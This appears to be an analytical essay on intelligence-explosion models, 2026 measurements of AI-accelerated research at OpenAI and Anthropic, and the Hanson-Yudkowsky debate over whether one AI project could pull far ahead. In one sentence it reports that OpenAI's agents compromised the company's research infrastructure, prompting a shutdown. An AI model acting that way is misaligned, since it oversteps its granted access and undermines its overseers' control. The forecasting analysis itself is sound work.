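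The calculation is cautious in another respect, because it starts when AI has taken over all of AI research but assumes the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, as it does now. Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers a company could run at that point. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do the research a human does in a day. If expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems, that is enough for about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A workforce of that size would probably speed up research immediately, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, before any feedback builds up.

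### When some tasks still need people

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. Tadepalli, who like Chan works at the research organisation GovAI, built a model around this problem. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

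The new model divides AI research into many tasks, as Aghion and colleagues did in 2017. Software can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing power can do on those tasks. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) had made a similar distinction for research in general, from cancer drugs to software design, with a separate term for the strength of bottlenecks.

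Tadepalli defines a rate of return for each kind of improvement:

- **Efficiency returns** are how many times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
- **Capability returns** are how many times the ceiling on research output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The ceiling is what a company could produce with unlimited AI labour, when only the tasks that need people hold it back.
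- **Binding returns** are the smaller of the two.

With the number of chips and human researchers fixed, an explosion happens only if the binding returns, the smaller number, are above 1. The smaller number decides the outcome because unautomated tasks and a shortage of chips can each limit output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, automating 90% of research tasks raises output at most 100-fold, however many AIs a company runs. If AI can do almost every task, but a company with 1,000 human researchers has only enough chips to run AI that matches 19,000 more, it has the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, and its output can be at most 20 times the original level. Automating the last few tasks would not raise that limit, because the same AI labour would be spread over more tasks.

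Progress keeps accelerating only if the supply of AI labour and the ceiling both keep rising fast enough. In this model, some tasks always need people, but an explosion can still happen if the share of those tasks shrinks quickly. The speed of automation therefore matters before automation is complete, whereas the usual derivation of r starts from full automation.

Tadepalli estimated efficiency returns from two growth rates. The amount of work AI could do with a fixed amount of computing power grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07. This is the usual r, except that it mainly measures gains in the efficiency of running AI rather than training it.

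Capability was harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli found that each doubling of research effort cuts the human share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5. That raises the ceiling on output about 11-fold, or 3.45 doublings.

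| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Binding returns | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of simulations. No explosions happen in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, compared with 85% in the fifth where it grows fastest. The evidence on that growth is poor, and source estimates range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. So although the model adds a second condition for an explosion, its result still depends mostly on r, which is close to 1 and hard to measure.

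The capability estimate looks safer, but it relies on the time horizon. Ord compares the time horizon to engineers' mean time between failures. An AI that fails one in ten hour-long tasks works for ten hours between failures on average. That rises to 100 hours if it fails one in a hundred, and to infinity if it never fails.

The AI 2027 forecasters and titotal disagree about whether a time horizon can become infinite. It can, but an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kind of task in the test. As Ord notes, the AI might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. If some research tasks require creativity or learning from few examples, the share of work that needs people could stop shrinking even while the time horizon keeps growing.

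### How many copies a better mind is worth

Cunningham and colleagues describe the feedback as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. They describe the strength of each step by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the loop's overall strength. If the result is above 1, progress accelerates without extra people or chips.

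They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. In past models, each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute added about 6.5 points. If the returns to research are about 1, as they assumed, each extra point has to increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to reach a strength of 1.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual increase in productivity is 9% per point. They base this on a report from Anthropic's engineers that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, so the loop seems too weak so far to sustain an acceleration. They also think the loop is getting stronger, which an average over 16 points would not show.

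Their paper also includes a direct way to compare better minds with more minds:

AI labour = K × C^γ

Here K is the computing power for running AI researchers, which sets how many copies a company can run, and C is their capability. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much capability matters relative to the number of copies. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 0.15 to 0.3 when C is e raised to the power of the index score. One extra point is then worth 16% to 35% more copies, and 16 extra points are worth between 11 and about 120 times as many.

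If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the gain in research effort from one point is roughly γ times the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. For the gain to reach 15%, that share would have to be about half if γ is 0.3, or the whole budget if γ is 0.15. Companies don't publish this share, and the figures for γ combine two older studies that used different tasks, so this is a rough guide at best.

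The formula partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint because it represents better minds and assigns each a worth in ordinary minds. But it also implies that enough copies of a weak AI can always replace a strong one, which Yudkowsky denied. Tadepalli avoids this implication for research as a whole, since no number of AIs can do a task that is beyond their ability. Within each task, though, outstanding work counts the same as adequate work done at a lower cost.

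Tadepalli's measure of capability also covers only tasks people can do. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as higher efficiency. Hanson could reasonably say that a single quantity of labour is good enough if quality and quantity trade off at a steady rate. The 2026 models can represent AI that contributes to research more cheaply, quickly or widely, but none represents a mind that makes discoveries no number of human-level researchers could make. Yudkowsky cared most about that kind of mind, and there is no data on how one would do research.

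A single measure of capability can hide other differences too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI progressed slowly in jobs where success is hard to check or data is scarce.

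Even the narrow feedback could end quickly if AI can improve only some parts of the process. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

### Many loops at once

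All of these calculations model one feedback loop at a time, but Hanson argued in 2008 that dozens of factors help one another grow and usually produce only steady exponential growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out when growth in such a network becomes explosive. In their model, research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in all of them.

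Two loops that would each fizzle alone can explode together. Let A be the quality of software and B the quality of chips, and suppose that they improve according to

dA/dt = A^0.6 × B^0.5 and dB/dt = B^0.6 × A^0.5

If chips stop improving, the exponent for software is 0.6, so its relative growth slows. But if chips and software both improve and start at the same level, they stay equal, and each grows at a rate proportional to A^1.1. This is the basic takeoff equation with p = 1.1, so relative growth accelerates.

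In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other industries led to a singularity within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks did not prevent this as long as automation advanced quickly enough.

This is a better answer to Hanson than a model with a single loop, because it includes the kind of mutual support he described, along with diminishing returns. It doesn't show that he was wrong about the past, when people did nearly all the research. Ord notes that the model counts efficiency as progress and starts with AI that matches people at research, so it too describes more AI labour. The model also links software, which companies can update quickly, to chips and factories, which take years to build, so the length of each loop could matter a great deal.

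### Why fixed cycles never reach infinity

In the continuous equations behind r, every small improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to find the improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, the epidemiologists' term for the time between one infection and the next. In AI, the generation time ranges from decades for a new chip-printing technology, to months for a better training method, to seconds for a change in the software around a model. He expects the very short cycles to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the AI changes.

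To see the effect of generation time, suppose AI starts at level 2 and each cycle adds the square of the current level. The first cycle adds 4 and the second adds 36.

| Cycles completed | Level of AI | Increase during the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | |
| 1 | 6 | 3-fold |
| 2 | 42 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 1,806 | 43-fold |
| 4 | 3,263,442 | 1,807-fold |

Growth is far faster than exponential, since exponential growth would multiply the level by the same factor each cycle. After ten cycles, the level has more than 400 digits. But if every cycle takes three months, only 40 cycles fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so the level never becomes infinite.

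Starting from 2, the continuous version, dA/dt = A^2, reaches infinity after half a cycle, before the first improvement in the table is ready. Continuous equations with faster-than-exponential growth rarely stay finite, though Sandberg's 2010 review includes one that does. With cycles of fixed length, such growth always stays finite.

A singularity is possible only if the cycles keep getting shorter. In the popular version of Solomonoff's argument, for example, each one takes half as long as the last. But it isn't enough for the cycles to shrink towards zero. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, about 12,000 fit into the first ten years and 270 million into the first twenty, but no finite period contains infinitely many.

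Ord's singularity theorem combines these results. The level becomes infinite by some finite date if and only if infinitely many cycles fit into the time before that date and the gains eventually carry the level past every finite value. Even enormous gains can't produce a singularity if the cycles shrink too slowly. When the cycles shrink fast enough, adding just 1 to the level each time is sufficient.

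The theorem also limits what we can conclude from a measured value of r. In the basic equation, the exponent is constant, so measuring it once is enough to determine whether growth will explode. Ord shows that with a more general relationship, observations over a limited stretch can't determine this, because returns may rise or fall later. Even monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% don't imply a singularity. If the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating but stay finite at every date.

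The theorem matters in practice, even though hardly anyone expects AI to become literally infinite, because cycles probably have a minimum length and could reach it long before AI nears the limits of intelligence. Ord describes one plausible sequence in which each cycle multiplies ability by the same amount. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace human researchers set, then accelerates as automation shortens the cycles. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster pace, and eventually levels off.

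This sequence resembles Hanson's view of economic history, in which growth jumps from one exponential rate to a faster one. Hanson based his view on past economies, whereas Ord derives his from a minimum cycle length. Ord points out that progress could still be fast without accelerating, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. When research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly improvements can build on one another.

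That limit could affect the 17-month estimate by Chan and colleagues. The last four of its nine doublings take only about three months in total, but they note that a single training run can already take that long or longer. A company that depended on full training runs would therefore have to achieve all four doublings, a 16-fold improvement, in one run, without the better AI that the equation assumes would be available after each doubling.

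The company might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Davidson and Houlden found that retraining makes little difference, but they assumed that it keeps getting faster, which a minimum training time would eventually prevent. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

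## Measurements of AI research automation in 2026

Most of the numbers in these models came from old trends, small surveys or guesses. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published data on how much of their own research AI was doing, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether progress there had sped up.

The new data cover three quantities that are easy to confuse. Task completion is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and it helps estimate the automated share in models like Davidson's and Tadepalli's. Personal productivity is how much more a researcher gets done with AI, and it helps estimate the amount of research labour. The rate of progress is how quickly a company's models improve. Comparing it with the earlier rate gives an initial speed-up like the one Davidson and Houlden had to assume, though theirs was for fully automated research.

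Suppose a project takes a researcher eight days, four spent writing code and four spent deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If AI writes the code instantly but the researcher still has to do the rest in sequence, the project takes four days, so it goes only twice as fast. If the project also has to wait four days for a training run, AI shortens it from twelve days to eight, a speedup of only 1.5 times.

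### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were completing an estimated 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This figure is for October, up from 23% in March, and counts only tasks the agents finished without help.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

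In a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had explained how it judged earlier tasks. It took real requests from its researchers, sorted them by how long a person would probably need to complete them, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Tasks with clear outcomes are probably easier for AI, so the success rate for all research could be lower.

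The rise from 23% to 46% also depends on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. It could understate how much the agents improved if researchers began delegating harder tasks. For example, if agents complete 80 of 100 easy tasks, and researchers then also give them 100 harder ones, of which they complete 20, the success rate falls from 80% to 50% even though the agents complete more tasks. The rise could also overstate the improvement if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

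In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. OpenAI expected its overall progress to speed up less than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time and computing power might become a tighter limit.

OpenAI's use of agents grew even faster than their success rate. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report this had risen to $2,400. In August, agents across the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But these figures measure how much AI labour OpenAI uses, so three days of agent work count the same whether the task fails or succeeds.

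### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic measured the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "led", meaning that people gave Claude only high-level supervision. This share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% in August, according to figures quoted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

Under Davidson's rule, automating 26% of research tasks would make research 1.35 to 2.5 times as fast. The comparison is rough because people still spend time on supervision, and Claude also helps with much of the work it doesn't lead.

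Anthropic's own estimate that month was within this range. The company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, with models scoring too close to the maximum for further improvement to show. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with METR's tests of public models.

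### How much faster researchers work

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who says that some colleagues disagree with him, estimated the real gain. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 1, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This elasticity describes tasks within a researcher's job, so it differs from σ, which is between labour and compute.

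Anthropic's figure doesn't fit the simple case in which the other half of the work is a strict bottleneck. A researcher who finishes twice as many projects needs only twice as much code, so code output should have doubled at most. Either people can replace some of their other work with code, for instance by testing an idea instead of thinking it through, or much of the new code is worth little.

In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote longer code when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as many lines. If the same holds at Anthropic, and AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. His central guess is that AI coding tools make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

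Staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer such complicated quantitative questions accurately. In its 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI and used much weaker models, but the trial shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

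The question can also be interpreted in different ways. Anthropic's staff had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain strictly, as AI being as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, and considers a gain that large very unlikely. Someone could truthfully report being 12 times as fast at the tasks they now give to AI and still fall well short of this standard.

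Even a correct estimate of how much AI raises researchers' productivity has to be converted into an estimate of how much it speeds up progress. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes progress 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. For progress to go twice as fast, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive.

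### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the overall rate directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including headcount, training compute and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They didn't test the unreleased models themselves. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

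Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks, meaning those whose results a computer or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

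Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which fits Kaplan's later statement about algorithmic progress. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the acceleration.

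The public can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, co-first author of the scaling-laws paper and now responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but the exact speed-up was hard to determine.

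METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

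METR's estimate is the best available evidence on the initial speed-up, but it describes research that people still direct. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff saw early signs that it soon might. Davidson and Houlden's median of 8 is for AI that has replaced every researcher, so a factor of 2 before that point neither confirms nor contradicts it.

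### Patel, Naam and the strength of the feedback

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counts METR's finding among his reasons for expecting superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and possibly within months. He expected automating AI research to compress so much progress into one year that AI would soon match the best experts in every field.

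Progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. In two years, AI went from struggling with secondary-school competitions to solving, in 88 hours, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems. Ord objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved the prize problem without those abilities. He thinks they matter even less in AI research, because companies want methods that work and don't need a theory of why. The best-known example is the transformer, which he believes researchers could have invented two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

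The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method may require a large experiment. In 2015, AI that could quickly combine old ideas would have produced many candidates besides the transformer, and someone would still have had to find out which one worked at scale.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, took the opposite position in his September 2026 essay "Where's the intelligence explosion?", arguing that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is weaker than people claim. METR published its estimate two months later, but a doubled rate of progress doesn't refute his argument, because he and Patel disagree about how much each further improvement in AI will speed up the next one. The exponent p in the basic equation represents this effect.

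METR's figures are compatible with very different values of p. Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. If each further two years' worth doubles the pace again, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the series reaches its limit after two years, as in the popular version of Solomonoff's argument. If AI tools instead gave research a single boost, the pace stays at twice the old one, and the next two calendar years bring four years' worth of progress.

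Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, leans towards the first reading. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also considers the central finding significant, but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

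The absence of visible bottlenecks somewhat supports Patel's view. But bottlenecks are hardest to see early on, because extra labour speeds up research for a while even when σ is low. If the loop is still weak but getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues thought, Naam could be right about 2026 but wrong about 2028.

### Why a doubled pace doesn't reveal σ or r

If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. The substitution formula then gives the increase in research labour needed for that speedup, assuming labour and compute have equal weight and research compute is unchanged.

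| σ | Increase in labour needed for a 1.8-fold speed-up | Largest speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 0.7 | 4 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 9 times | 2 times |

Estimates of how much faster Anthropic's researchers work range from Kwa's factor of 2.5 to the staff's 12, which is consistent with every row of the table. If the staff are nearly right, σ is probably close to 0.5, and Anthropic has already had most of the speed-up that labour can provide without more chips. If researchers are only about three times as productive, the data show no sign of a ceiling. In this model, higher estimates of personal productivity therefore imply less room for an explosion. A better measurement of personal productivity would help determine σ more than another estimate of the overall rate would.

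The returns to software research, r, are even harder to estimate from these data, because r affects progress only after the first speed-up. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed, β is 1, and progress has just reached twice its old pace. After software has doubled three more times, progress will be 3 times as fast as the old pace if r is 1.2, but only 1.3 times as fast if r is 0.8. Neither figure would have surprised METR in October 2026, so a second assessment with the same precision couldn't distinguish the two cases. If software initially doubles every 4.5 months, the three doublings before that second assessment would take 12 to 16 months.

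The stock of chips isn't fixed either. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. In his formula, that raises research input about 1.6-fold a year before AI adds any labour. Progress at Anthropic could therefore keep accelerating even if r is below 1, and an outside observer would see much the same curve as in a software intelligence explosion.

A sudden change in compute would be more informative, which is why Epoch AI proposed experiments with research budgets. OpenAI unintentionally came close to running such an experiment. On 20 July 2026, it temporarily shut down a system it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while the researchers and their agents kept working. If OpenAI had measured how much its algorithms improved during those weeks, it would have had evidence about σ.

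Further restrictions in August had a much smaller overall effect. They cut the chips assigned to OpenAI's most advanced class of models by 59% in a week, but researchers moved other training and experiments onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI published these figures to show how much its safety measures had disrupted its work, and didn't report how either episode affected the pace of algorithmic progress.

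## Whether one project would pull far ahead

A company that doubles its pace of progress pulls ahead of its rivals only if they don't speed up as much. In his closing summary in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson accepted that the AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly, but wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether one project or system would pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

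### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson's first posts compared the imaginary company UberTool with Engelbart's team, whose ideas spread widely although the team itself displaced nobody. Yudkowsky noted that one of those ideas, the computer mouse, did come into use around the world.

A few days later Hanson listed about fifteen factors that affect how far an industry's best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if companies buy from one another, since a winner's gains then help its suppliers too.

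Hanson thought leads had shrunk over the course of history. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, whereas many societies gained from farming and industry. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily. In 2013 he added that the last three jumps in growth (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) had each spread their gains more equally than the one before. He called these three events a useful but weak guide.

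Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and suggested more. The most important to him was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output improves its ability to produce more. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood it.

### When a project can keep its gains

Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure with arithmetic. Suppose a team produces only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from the outside world. If it makes itself 50% more productive, its progress speeds up by only 0.5%. A team that produced all its own progress would get the full 50%, and could use the gain to improve itself again. So a project can pull far ahead only if it does most of the relevant work itself. Yudkowsky expected that an AI capable of doing its own research would meet this condition. With advanced nanotechnology, it could also do without other people's factories and power stations.

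Yudkowsky's most extreme example was a race to create uploads that think 10,000 times as fast as people. A lead of fifty minutes would give the winner about a year of thinking time, and a lead of one day would give it 27 years. He wanted to show that races become less stable as competitors depend less on anyone else. He didn't expect the future to look like this example.

Hanson answered with excerpts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky means economic self-sufficiency). He argued that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient factories, space colonies and AIs because people haven't accepted how much they depend on one another. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade remain far more capable. He added that even complete automation wouldn't make production local, because each group could automate one part of the work and ship the results to the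 others.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would form concepts in what amounted to different languages, even if they ran the same code. He thought AIs with different designs would find it even harder to exchange knowledge or improvements, so each project's gains would stay within that project. Hanson replied that new technologies usually appear in a wide variety of styles and then settle on common standards, and that developers who stick with odd standards fall behind.

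Hanson and Yudkowsky have each been partly right. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and most other developers of leading language models adopted it, which is the convergence Hanson predicted. But companies still mostly train their models from data, as Yudkowsky expected, instead of assembling them from knowledge that other companies' models have acquired. I think the shared architecture matters more to whether one project would pull far ahead, because an idea that improves one company's transformer will probably improve a rival's too.

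In 2011 Hanson made a related argument that still seems strong. Fast hardware and editable code are advantages over human brains, but every AI team has them, so they can't put one team ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought the first prototype that really worked would have a large advantage anyway. Before their live debate that year, the audience favoured Yudkowsky's side of the motion by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards it favoured Hanson's by 33 to 32, and many more people were undecided.

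### What a six-month lead is worth

Most takeoff models can't be used to settle whether one project would pull far ahead, because they include only one research effort. Davidson's 2023 model tracks the largest training run in the world, GATE has one planner for the whole economy, and Ord's equations track a single level of ability, A. To include a rival, a modeller has to assume how quickly the rival learns to do what the leader has done.

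Suppose a rival does everything the leading project does, six months later. At today's pace, the rival is half a year of ordinary progress behind. Now suppose the leader automates its research and speeds up tenfold. In the six months before the rival does the same, the leader makes five years of ordinary progress. From then on, the rival is five years of ordinary progress behind, although it still reaches each step six months after the leader. This is why Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

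A gap can also widen without a sudden jump. The table compares the leader's level of A with that of a rival who is always six months behind. It uses the basic takeoff equation, dA/dt = k × A^p, with k at 0.25 as before.

| Years elapsed | Leader's level relative to rival's, p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 times | 1.13 times | 1.13 times |
| 2 | 1.11 times | 1.13 times | 1.25 times |
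| 3 | 1.10 times | 1.13 times | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 | 1.09 times | 1.13 times | 2 times |
| 3.9 | 1.09 times | 1.13 times | 6 times |

The same six-month delay becomes less important if p is below 1 and much more important if p is above 1. In the simple software model, p is above 1 whenever r is, so the dispute about the returns to software research also matters to the question of whether one project would pull far ahead.

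This calculation assumes that the leader's actions don't affect the rival's delay. Measured in months of ordinary progress, the gap is the leader's pace multiplied by the delay. If leaks and copying cut the delay from six months to one, a leader going ten times as fast would be ten months ahead instead of five years. To keep the gap at the original six months, the delay would have to fall to 18 days.

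A rival would find it hard to catch up with the leading project if it needed a full training run, which can take three months or more, to use what it had learned. It could skip the training run by stealing the finished model.

Shared chip suppliers also limit the leader's advantage over its rival. In Davidson and Houlden's forecast, half of recent AI progress comes from software and half from computing power. If both companies buy chips from the same suppliers and only software research speeds up tenfold, the leader's overall pace rises 5.5-fold. A six-month delay then equals two years and nine months of ordinary progress, rather than the five years it would equal if all progress sped up tenfold.

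The gap would shrink again if the leader's progress slowed, for instance because it was approaching the limits of software. If progress returned to its original pace, a six-month delay would again amount to six months of ordinary progress. A temporary lead could still matter if the leader used it to do something its rivals couldn't reverse.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) did include rivals, placing them three to nine months behind a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. In the takeoff forecast behind the scenario, AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in about nine months if each step takes as long as its central estimate. When OpenBrain reached superintelligence, a rival nine months behind would have only just developed a superhuman coder. A rival three months behind would already have passed the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, and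 would be doing software research at least 25 times as fast as people could without AI.

The shortest and longest delays in that range therefore lead to quite different outcomes. Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed this range, so their scenario shows what a lead could do but isn't evidence of how long one would last.

### How close the leading companies are

Hanson thought the evidence from real AI systems favoured him. In *Foom Update* (May 2022), he wrote that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against one system becoming vastly better than the others. He also noted that these systems had done almost no self-improvement. The small gap between them is therefore limited evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expected a project to pull away only once its AI was doing much of the research.

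The 2026 measurements come from a period when AI was doing more of the work in AI research. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic fell when METR included models from other developers, so Anthropic might have been speeding up more than its competitors. But both of METR's explanations for the difference were about the test scores themselves, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic was pulling away. If Anthropic did double its pace, a rival that stayed six months behind would now be behind by a year of progress at the old pace.

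Companies also seem to publish less than they used to. Google published how the transformer worked, whereas Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence because that evidence could help other developers go faster. Hanson's argument relies on information leaking, and keeping the best methods secret removes one of the easiest ways for rivals to catch up. Employees can still take ideas to new jobs, and rivals can guess at some methods from the finished products.

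### Hanson's later position

Hanson has kept his view of locality. In 2014, responding to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he asked how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He argued that if better software makes software easier to write, it should help people outside the project almost as much. A project can hide its work to keep others from building on it, but it then gives up the income from selling that work. He thought people who pictured one project inventing superintelligence were making the same mistake as someone in the year 1000 who heard that a powerful thing called industry was coming and pictured a single blacksmith forging it alone.

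By then Hanson's argument was mostly about how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. *Robin Hanson Asks Why Not Wait on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that foom postulates far more lumpiness than the history of innovation, including machine learning, suggests. The post adds that Yudkowsky claims to derive this lumpiness from general principles, while Hanson treats it as an unsupported assumption.

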